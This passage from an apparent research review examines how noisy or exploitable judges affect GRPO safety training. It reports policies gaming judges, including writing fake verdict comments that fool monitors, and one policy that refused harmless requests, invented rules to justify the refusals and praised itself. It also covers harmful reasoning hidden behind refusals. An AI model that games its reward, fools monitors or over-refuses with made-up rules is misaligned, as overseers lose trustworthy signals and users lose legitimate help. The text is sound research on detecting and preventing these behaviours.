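False positives harm training more when right answers are rare, and false negatives harm it more when right answers are common. If only 50 of 1,000 answers are right, for example, a 10 per cent false-positive rate lets 95 wrong ones pass, so most of the rewarded answers are wrong. Developers training a model that complies with most harmful requests should therefore worry more about harmful answers being marked as safe, while those refining a model that is already fairly safe should worry more about safe answers being marked as harmful.

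In experiments on mathematics and programming, false positives reduced performance more than false negatives did. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics averaged 48.4 per cent accuracy with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10 per cent false negatives and 46.8 with 10 per cent false positives. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern from programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, in which the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The formula would predict this pattern if right answers were rarer than wrong ones during training.

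Random errors also create a training signal in groups that should have none. If all eight answers to a harmful prompt are harmful and each has a 10 per cent chance of passing by mistake, at least one passes 57 per cent of the time. If exactly one passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65. Because chance decides which answers pass, the resulting updates tend to cancel out over many groups, but they make training less stable.

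### The point at which learning reverses

Rad and colleagues use the formula to predict how training will end. Let w be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to a prompt, and η the learning rate. In their simplified model, w changes over time as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer. If J is 0, right and wrong answers pass equally often and the policy only drifts. If J is below 0, wrong answers pass more often than right ones, and training makes them more common until they dominate. When the two error rates are equal, J reaches 0 at an error rate of 50 per cent. In experiments that trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with different amounts of noise, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

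The model also predicts that, with any positive J, noise affects how fast training improves accuracy but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are. In the second case, halving the remaining errors requires doubling the training time.

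El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise also lowers the final accuracy when training includes a KL penalty. At the end point, the reward's push away from the reference model balances the penalty's pull towards it:

$$\frac{1-w}{w}=\frac{1-w_{\mathrm{ref}}}{w_{\mathrm{ref}}}\;e^{\,J/(\beta\sigma)}$$

Here w<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model's share of wrong answers and β is the KL coefficient. Reward errors weaken the training signal towards correct answers but don't weaken the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference model. Suppose the reference model is right half the time and the error rates are again 10 and 20 per cent. With β at 1, accuracy settles at about 82 per cent, whereas with clean rewards it would approach 100. With β at 0.1, accuracy approaches 100 per cent with or without the errors.

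The two theories therefore agree when the KL penalty is weak. KL coefficients in safety projects range from very weak to strong, so the same scorer's errors could slow training in one project and limit the final result in another. The exact figures come from an idealised model, but a strong penalty is a good reason to want more accurate scores.

### Flipping rewards at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems. Each time a prompt came up, they inverted the test results for its whole group of responses with a fixed probability. With clean rewards, the model's average score late in training was 89.0 out of 100. Inverting up to 20 per cent of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point, and inverting 30 per cent lowered it by 2 points. At 40 per cent, performance dropped substantially. These estimates are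 uncertain, and the true loss at 20 per cent could be as much as 2.9 points.

Inverting a group reverses the sign of all its advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its clean value, or 0.6 times when p is 20 per cent. The formula for J gives the same factor when both error rates are 20 per cent.

Inverting the rewards of single answers did more harm than inverting those of whole groups. At a noise rate of 10 per cent, Plesner and colleagues reported a best score of 0.864 with single answers inverted and 0.891 with whole groups inverted, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. A likely reason is that inverting a whole group can't create a difference between answers that had the same reward. If all eight answers pass, inverting the group makes all eight fail, and the advantages are still zero. Inverting only one makes that answer look worse than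 seven others of the same quality. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs per model.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a model with about 1 billion parameters on school mathematics. Training with exact rewards raised accuracy to 44.4 per cent, from 18.3 per cent for the untrained model with three worked examples in its prompt. With 10 per cent of rewards flipped, two runs kept 91 and 106 per cent of that gain. Training with a reward for format alone kept 30 and 16 per cent. Rewarding the wrong criterion, even if the format rule applied it perfectly, lost far more of the gain than random errors did.

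Tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 76 per cent on MATH-500 without noise and 72 per cent when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the published results may overstate how much noise other models can tolerate.

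### Labels that stay wrong

Random flips may reward an answer once and reject it the next time, whereas a wrong label in a dataset causes the same error every time the problem comes up.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most combinations of model and subject, test results stayed close to those from clean training with up to 30 per cent of labels wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent wrong. At 50 per cent, Llama models got worse in mathematics and science, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

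Llama's training reward for mathematics rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests that the model was memorising answers. Rahman and colleagues then pre-trained Llama-3.2-3B further on mathematics and used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. After both steps, reinforcement learning improved the model even when 70 per cent of labels were wrong. A policy that already reasons well about a subject may therefore tolerate more label errors. The equivalent for safety training is less clear, since skill in mathematics doesn't imply skill in judging risk.

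*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the earlier claims of robustness. Zhu and Kang checked the "incorrect" labels that Shao and colleagues had used, and 8 of the first 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers were right but written in a different form. They cleaned the data in four steps.

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem.
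2. A program checked whether the supposedly wrong label matched any of them.
3. GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that the program had missed.
4. The researchers inspected samples of 100 labels and revised GPT-5's instructions until a new sample contained no errors.

This removed 16.4 per cent of the labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on them scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on clean data, about the same as when rewarded for format alone. Averaged over five benchmarks, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100 per cent. With half the labels wrong, five modified versions of GRPO still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training.

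Human mistakes had the same effect. Zhu and Kang found errors in 62 per cent of 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Models trained on the corrected set were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the original.

They go too far in calling the earlier findings invalid. Their cleaning undermines the result for incorrect labels but doesn't explain the gain from random rewards, which use no labels. A loss of 1.5 points at 10 per cent also fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that moderate noise leaves results close to clean training. Their objection to random flips is more convincing, because a fixed rule applied to a wrong label makes the same mistake every time.

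*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong labels do more damage when the model can produce the wrong answer given by the label. If it never does, all its answers score 0 and the group provides no training signal. If it sometimes does, GRPO reinforces the mistake. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks after training on 800 problems. Its average before training was 24.8 per cent.

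| Wrong labels (%) | Accuracy when the model cannot produce the wrong answer (%) | Accuracy when it can (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30 | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50 | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90 | 36.2 | 21.7 |

In safety training, the model can nearly always produce the response that a wrong label rewards, which is often a plain refusal. Mislabelled safety prompts therefore resemble the more damaging kind of mislabelled mathematics problem, where the model can produce the wrong answer that is rewarded.

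Yang and colleagues also tried repairing labels during training. Their method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has been consistent and is becoming more frequent. When half the labels were wrong answers that the model could itself produce, the method raised accuracy from 35.5 to 41.9 per cent. It relies on the most common answer usually being right, but in safety training the most common response may be the one that training is meant to change. If a model usually complies with some harmful request, the method could relabel that request as harmless. It could also relabel ordinary questions as harmful if the model is becoming too cautious.

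### Correcting for known error rates

If a project knows both error rates, it can remove the average effect of random errors with a standard formula:

$$\hat r=\frac{r-f_+}{1-f_+-f_-}$$

With a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and a false-negative rate of 20 per cent, the correction changes a pass to 1.29 and a fail to −0.14. A right answer then earns an average of (0.8 × 1.29) − (0.2 × 0.14), or 1, and a wrong answer averages 0, as they would with a perfect scorer. The correction also makes individual scores more extreme, especially when J is close to 0.

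El Mansouri and colleagues apply their version of this correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would cancel a correction made directly to the rewards. They estimated the error rates of existing reward models on labelled data, then used those models for training. The correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming, compared with training on the same rewards without it.

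Part of this gain may depend on the training setup. Gupta and Joshi trained with a KL penalty but no clip, and restoring the clip in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar correction from another team as effectively a change in the learning rate. That makes sense for independent errors, which shrink the useful signal but don't change its direction.

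Noise corrections work less well when errors depend on the question. Zhu and Kang tested one that brought no consistent improvement in mathematics, even when they gave it the true noise rate for the labels, and it didn't reliably help on the database questions either.

### What carries over to safety judges

Random errors at the rates typical of safety scorers would slow training without reversing it. Even the phrase list in *JailbreakBench*, which wrongly flagged most harmless responses, has a J of 0.27. But the list makes the same mistake whenever the same phrase appears. Guards and LLM judges also tend to repeat their mistakes on similar answers, so their average error rates are a much weaker guide to how they would affect training.

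Suppose a judge passes 5 per cent of harmful answers and fails 5 per cent of safe ones on nine-tenths of prompts. On the remaining tenth, which are about medicine, it passes 70 per cent of harmful answers and fails 50 per cent of safe ones. These figures are invented, but when Lee and colleagues tested a yes-or-no reward, they found the clearest rise in missed harm on health prompts. If each topic has the same mix of safe and harmful answers, the judge's overall J is 0.79, which looks good, but its J on medical prompts is −0.2. GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the medical groups push the policy towards harmful answers. Training on other topics may outweigh this, but a correction based on the overall error rates would not fix it, because it would enlarge the wrong signal along with the right one.

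Some systematic errors do little harm because the policy can avoid them. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a scorer that rejected correct answers in a certain format. The models dropped the format, and their accuracy eventually came close to that of clean training. If a safety judge wrongly flags one phrase, the policy might similarly learn to use a different one. But if the judge flags every useful answer on a topic, rewording doesn't help, and refusing may be the only way to earn the reward.

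False positives that depend on an answer's wording are more dangerous than random ones because training can reinforce the wording that triggers them. Guard classifiers can make mostly this kind of error, for example when an answer opens with a refusal and then helps. J and the corrections above don't account for a policy learning to give answers that trigger more errors.

Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a smaller judge in safety training, which indirectly tests how much reward error GRPO tolerates. The smaller judge's average scoring error was twice as large, but the trained model's safety score barely fell. This suggests some tolerance, but the comparison did not measure over-refusal, where most of the harm from false alarms would appear, and the two judges may also have made different kinds of errors.

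A direct test would corrupt a known share of the rewards in safety training, at random in one run and only on certain topics in another. It would then use a reference judge to measure harm and over-refusal in each run. These runs would be affordable at the scale of Kim and colleagues' TARS recipe.

Before training, a project can estimate J for each topic. With 50 safe and 50 harmful labelled responses on a topic, an estimate of 0.7 would have a margin of error of about 0.14, precise enough to rule out a reversed signal. This requires reliable labels, though, and people often disagree about borderline responses, as they did in Lee and colleagues' audit.

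## Whether a stronger judge prevents exploitation

Some researchers expect a more capable judge to largely prevent exploitation because it makes fewer mistakes. Others argue that training will still lead the policy to exploit the remaining errors, so a stronger judge only delays exploitation or changes its form. The disagreement concerns errors that a policy can learn to trigger, since GRPO tolerates random errors fairly well.

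### Judge strength in school mathematics

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested this most directly, using GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The judge read a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward was the judge's calibrated probability that the solution was right. Wang trained 12 combinations of policy and judge for 150 to 250 steps, with two to four random seeds each. The judges didn't change during training, and there was no KL penalty.

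Wang first set a threshold for each combination at which the judge accepted 80 per cent of correct answers. Let FPR<sub>0</sub> be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training, and FPR the share it accepted later. The fooled fraction is

$$h=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16 per cent of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 47 per cent in steps 101 to 150, so its fooled fraction was (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or about 0.37. Wang calls the average over those steps the plateau.

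The table also gives each judge's AUC before training, which is the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Where an entry has two figures, the first is for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which started at 33 per cent accuracy, and the second is for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which started at 61 per cent.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Plateau | Accuracy at step 150 (%) |
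|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Both | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 9 / 43 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Both | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 25 / 59 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Both | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.37 / 0.41 | 33 / 61 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Both | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 11 / 44 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 30 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 2 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 21 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.98 | 47 |

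By the end, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted nearly every wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter judge was much harder to exploit, with a plateau of about 0.4, but it still accepted about half of the wrong answers. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69 (95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14).

Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, but size predicted the plateau poorly across families. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. AUC did not fully predict the plateau either. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B both had an AUC of 0.84 with the smaller policy, but their plateaus were 0.67 and 0.82.

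Most of the wrong answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, so a filter for strange text would not have caught them. Of 220 that Wang examined, 127 took a wrong approach to the problem and 54 contained a slip in arithmetic. In one, every step was right until the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

No judge raised a policy's accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage of training. To check whether the judges were limiting the gains, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its lack of progress may have come from the short training run.

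### What the 12 combinations cannot settle

The results could reflect the judge's accuracy or the gap in capability between the judge and the policy. If they reflect the gap, a judge that works at first will become easier to exploit as the policy improves over a long training run.

Wang measured the gap between judge and policy by putting the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy on the same logarithmic scale and subtracting one from the other. The gap alone did not determine how long a judge resisted exploitation. It was 2.40 for the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 1.49 for the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one, but the fooled fraction reached 0.5 sooner for the first pair, in about 26 steps compared with 90. Another two policy-judge combinations showed the same pattern.

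These comparisons count against the gap explanation, but they don't rule it out. The gap is partly calculated from AUC, and the two are hard to separate with only two policies. The difference between their correlations with the plateau was −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. Neither measure's correlation with the speed of exploitation was clearly different from zero.

Wang also tried to predict the plateaus of three new judges before training against them. Ranking the judges by AUC gave the correct order, but a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

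The experiment provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, which are common when a small guard classifier scores a large reasoning model. Only Qwen3-0.6B was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy. It also came from a different model family, and Wang compared it with a judge whose plateau was already 0.97, which left almost no room for a worse result. All the judges answered without reasoning first, so a judge that checks each step might do better.

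### Stronger judges in medicine, science and chat

The best evidence for stronger judges comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a list of criteria, and the judge decided which ones an answer met. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83 per cent of medical criteria, and the stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, on 92 per cent.

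Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria the policy had just begun to earn credit for and calculated the share that all three panel members said it hadn't met.

| Judge | Wrong new credits, medicine (%) | Wrong new credits, science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39, rising to 65 | 63, rising to 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21, no upward trend | 19–28, no upward trend |

The stronger judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits, but it made the same kinds of mistake. For example, it often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A safety rule such as "declines and explains the risk" also has two parts, so a policy might earn full credit for refusing without explaining the risk.

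A stronger judge also couldn't fix the criteria themselves. Even with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, frontier judges that weren't given the criteria preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's. The trained model covered more points, but its answers became less accurate and less concise, and the criteria did little to penalise either flaw.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found, more worryingly, that chat models trained with GRPO exploited judges of every size tested when the judges scored answers without reasoning. The judges were Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, trained to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's scores, and GRPO ran for up to 1,200 steps. Larger judges delayed the exploitation and allowed a higher peak in quality, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

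Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 answers from the most successful policy trained with a judge that reasoned first, and found the same trick throughout. The policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, refused harmless requests, invented a rule to justify the refusal and praised its own response. Judges that reasoned first had seemed to solve the problem because gpt-oss-120b also rated the trained policies highly. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this behaviour did not stop it from giving high scores. GPT-4.1, judging creative writing on a separate benchmark, preferred the policy's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time.

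This result is directly relevant to safety training because the model had learned to present over-refusal as compliance with a written policy. The ratings rose quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps, whereas Lee and colleagues trained their safety models for 300, so short safety runs may end before a model learns such a strategy.

### Why accuracy is an incomplete test

A judge can be accurate on average over ordinary answers and still be exploited if the policy finds one kind of bad answer that the judge reliably accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO on mathematics, using judges that could see the correct answer. Fine-tuning one judge raised its accuracy from 93.3 to 97.9 per cent. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

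Their explanation is a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times \mathrm{FPR}$$

A pattern's exposure is N × p × FPR, where N is the number of responses per training step, p is how often the starting policy produces that kind of bad answer, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. If a step has 256 responses, 4 per cent of them merely claim to be correct, and the judge accepts 60 per cent of those, the policy gets about six undeserved rewards per step. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure, but it had the highest FPR in only six.

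Lyu and colleagues had to plant these patterns in the supervised data because the original model almost never produced them. Exposure is therefore good for ranking known weaknesses, but it can't reveal patterns nobody has thought to test. A safety project could still apply it to answers that refuse and then help, by counting how often the starting policy writes them and then measuring how often the judge passes them.

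Other work also finds that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), model-based checkers for mathematics are more accurate than rules on fixed test sets but easier to exploit in training. It recommends checkers that output a verdict directly rather than generating it as text, because they resisted manipulation better. That advice may not apply to safety, where guard classifiers tend to overrate responses containing refusal phrases. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that more accurate simulated monitors led to better-trained models, but real monitors did worse than this trend predicted. Misleading explanations and comments in the responses could fool the LLM judges used in that study.

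Size alone doesn't protect a judge from superficial text. In results that Gupta and Joshi survey, Llama-3-70B accepted replies containing no solution 80.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.0 per cent for OpenAI's o1, which are more capable models. Even o1's error rate can matter if a policy learns to produce such replies constantly.

### Adding a second safety judge

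Lee and colleagues tested a cheaper way to strengthen a safety judge. Jev scored every response, but when its confidence on a harmful prompt was below 0.93, GPT-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdict replaced its score. In another version, GPT-4o-mini scored all responses to harmful prompts. Jev still determined the penalty for refusing other prompts, because GPT-4o-mini was poor at recognising refusals in the cases that were difficult for Jev.

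The table shows both random seeds after 300 steps of GRPO on the two chat models.

| Policy and judge for harmful prompts | HarmBench attack success (%) | OR-Bench-Hard refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Llama, Jev | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 |
| Llama, Jev with GPT-4o-mini for uncertain cases | 2.3 / 9.7 | 49.7 / 39.3 |
| Llama, GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 / 7.7 | 29.7 / 31.5 |
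| Qwen, untrained | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Qwen, Jev | 5.3 / 4.7 | 47.8 / 76.9 |
| Qwen, Jev with GPT-4o-mini for uncertain cases | 6.0 / 23.7 | 74.3 / 17.7 |
| Qwen, GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 / 19.7 | 19.2 / 15.5 |

On Llama, sending uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini clearly increased over-refusal in both runs, while the drop in attack success was within the margin of error. On Qwen, the two runs differed too much to support a conclusion, and one ended with results close to the untrained model's.

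False alarms probably explain much of the increase on Llama. In the human audit of Jev-trained policies, 40 responses fell in the uncertain range. GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful ones but flagged 18 of the 31 harmless ones. Rewards based on such verdicts would penalise many responses that answer harmful prompts safely without plainly refusing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, caught eight of the nine harmful responses and flagged eight of the 31 harmless ones. It might therefore cause less over-refusal, but Lee and colleagues didn't train a policy with it.

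Using GPT-4o-mini alone gave mixed results. The attack success rate against Llama was low at the end of both runs, but in one run it had reached 73 per cent at step 100. On StrongREJECT, both Llama policies gave slightly more harmful help than the untrained model. Qwen improved only a little on HarmBench, though it refused about as few borderline prompts as before training.

Delegation also cannot correct Jev's confident misses, because they never reach the second judge. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 would have cut these misses from 11.2 to 1.9 per cent of harmful responses in WildGuardTest, but would have sent 63 per cent of all responses to the second judge.

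Even then, the second judge might not help. The audit had ten confident misses with a harmful final label. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one, the same one in both cases.

Ten responses are limited evidence that frontier judges share Jev's weaknesses, since a judge that catches a quarter of such cases would still miss all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The labels are also doubtful, because the two annotators never agreed that any of these responses was harmful. A more capable judge can't resolve cases that the written definition of harm leaves open unless the developers first clarify the definition.

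### Combining judges and updating them

Averaging several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 work out to about two effective votes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine frontier judges that found roughly the same number. A project that pays for nine judges may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

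Sampling one judge repeatedly is weaker still, because averaging reduces random variation but not systematic errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics at Google DeepMind, using the average of eight verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. The policy still learned to exploit the judge, mainly by writing comments that imitated the judge's verdict. Such comments appeared in about 90 per cent of its answers less than a third of the way through training. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the policy exploited it sooner.

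Giving the judge a critic worked better. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to argue against each solution, and the judge read both sides. This raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. The critic had to improve along with the policy, since fixed critics did no better than the judge alone.

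In safety training, a critic might point out harmful details that follow a refusal. Because it is rewarded for finding fault, it might also object to harmless details and increase over-refusal. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge by writing at length. The training algorithm was proprietary, so the result needs testing with GRPO.

Another option is to correct the judge with a small number of expert labels before training a policy against it, as Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) did in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Labeling the original model's answers did not prevent reward hacking, but it was reduced in tests on clinical notes and sycophancy when the labeled answers were chosen to resemble what the policy might later produce. A safety project that audits only ordinary refusals from its starting model could likewise fail to prevent reward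 hacking.

A project can also keep retraining the judge as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software, describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the policy's own attempts. The survey still considers keeping a judge reliable over long training an open problem. New versions of a judge don't necessarily help. Lee and colleagues found that an update to Jev left its confident misses almost unchanged.

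Changing the training algorithm may sometimes substitute for a better judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) added a penalty on large gradients. On GSM8K, a weaker judge with this penalty matched a stronger judge without it. A KL penalty also limited exploitation there, though it had failed in the much longer runs of Liu, Yu and colleagues.

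Having several judges is more clearly useful for evaluating a trained model than for rewarding it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which modifies models without further training, found that the safety gain measured by a three-judge majority on some smaller models could disappear or reverse under a single judge. *ShallowDefend* (2026) evaluated a safety-trained Qwen3-8B with five judges that were not used in its reward. The model ranked first or second in all 25 combinations of judge and benchmark, although the judges ranked the other methods differently. This consistency makes it less likely that the model had merely learned one judge's preferences, but it doesn't rule out an error shared by all five.

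## Whether to reward the reasoning or only the answer

Even with a capable judge, a project must decide which part of each rollout to score. In TARS, Kim and colleagues scored only the final answer. Jia and colleagues scored the reasoning trace and the answer as one text, and Rong and colleagues rewarded correct safety tags inside the trace. Other projects score the trace and the answer separately and train the tokens of each part on that part's score.

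A reward based only on the answer still trains the reasoning trace too. The projects disagree about whether to reward the trace separately as well.

### Harmful reasoning before a refusal

A model can work out how to do something harmful in its reasoning trace and then refuse. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge traces and answers separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to StrongREJECT. The trace was unsafe and the answer safe in 25.2 per cent of responses. Only 46.6 per cent of answers were safe, so more than half of the safe answers followed unsafe reasoning. Another 1.3 per cent of responses had a safe trace but an unsafe answer.

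This matters most for open models, whose users can read the trace. *Chain of Risk* (2026) rates the trace and the answer separately on 20 safety principles because either can be harmful when the other isn't.

But traces are harder to judge than answers. Yun and colleagues had five people label the traces and answers in 100 responses from another model distilled from DeepSeek, then compared six automated scorers with those labels.

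| Scorer | Correct on answers (%) | Correct on traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 85 |
| WildGuard | 87 | 77 |
| HarmBench classifier | 87 | 63 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 86 | 80 |
| StrongREJECT grader | 78 | 70 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 70 | 65 |

With 100 responses, a five-point gap for any one scorer could be chance, but all six did worse on traces. So a project that scores traces is probably adding a noisier signal than the one it already has.

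### Rewarding early recognition of harm

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, score both parts and add the results. Their method, SARA, gives a response to a harmful prompt the reward

$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{trace}}\,R_{\text{aware}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

A guard classifier supplies R<sub>trace</sub> and R<sub>answer</sub>, the probabilities that the trace and the answer are safe. For R<sub>aware</sub>, an LLM judge reads the trace sentence by sentence and finds the first one where the model recognises the harm and treats it as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. If k sentences come before it in a trace of N sentences, R<sub>aware</sub> is 1 − k/N. If the judge finds no such sentence, R<sub>aware</sub> is 0. When all other terms are at their maximum, the total reward for a 20-sentence trace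 is 1 if that sentence comes first, 0.75 if it comes eleventh and 0.5 if there is none.

Zhou and colleagues compared SARA with RECAP, an earlier method that rewards only the answer. Both methods used DAPO, and both started the traces of half the training samples with misleading text so that the model practised recovering from it. The table shows how changing the reward affected DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In the attack it refers to, someone starts the model's trace with harmful reasoning. "Consistent" means that the trace and the answer were both safe or both unsafe.

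| Reward | No attack: trace recognises harm (%) | No attack: safe answer (%) | No attack: consistent (%) | Attack: trace recognises harm (%) | Attack: safe answer (%) | Attack: consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (RECAP) | 71.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| Trace safety only | 65.4 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 64.2 | 99.4 | 84.4 |
| Recognition only | 71.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 71.6 | 93.3 | 81.5 |
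| All three parts (SARA) | 72.8 | 95.4 | 96.4 | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 |

Under attack, models trained with the full reward were much more likely to recognise harm in their traces, but gave slightly fewer safe answers. Without an attack, the full reward barely changed the traces and lowered answer safety by 3.4 points. The answer-only reward had already raised harm recognition without an attack from 56.6 to 71.0 per cent. Zhou and colleagues argue that answer-only rewards leave the reasoning largely unsupervised, but these results suggest that rewarding only the answer still brings much of the benefit to the reasoning.

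The gains in recognition may also be overstated, because the same judge rewarded safety-aware sentences in training and counted them in the evaluation. On the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, SARA scored higher than RECAP for helpfulness on this model (91.2 compared with 67.0) but lower on a 14-billion-parameter one (96.8 compared with 99.6).

Another drawback of SARA's reward is that a policy can earn the most by condemning the request in its opening sentence, before considering what the user might want. *RAPO* (2026) gives no credit for safety reasoning that is superficial or too long for the request, and −1 when the trace contains no safety reasoning. A judge must still decide how much reasoning each prompt needs.

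### Reasoning as a rubber stamp

Kim and Kumar (2026), who also worked on TARS, argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They think these early verdicts contribute to over-refusal. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and scored each trace and answer with the Moderation API. Most traces stayed safe throughout, but when a trace became harmful, the answer tended to become harmful too.

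In one example, a user asks how a passenger could sneak a package through an airport. Qwen3-4B's trace opens with a statement that this is a potential act of smuggling that breaks Chinese law, and the rest of the trace is a plan for the refusal.

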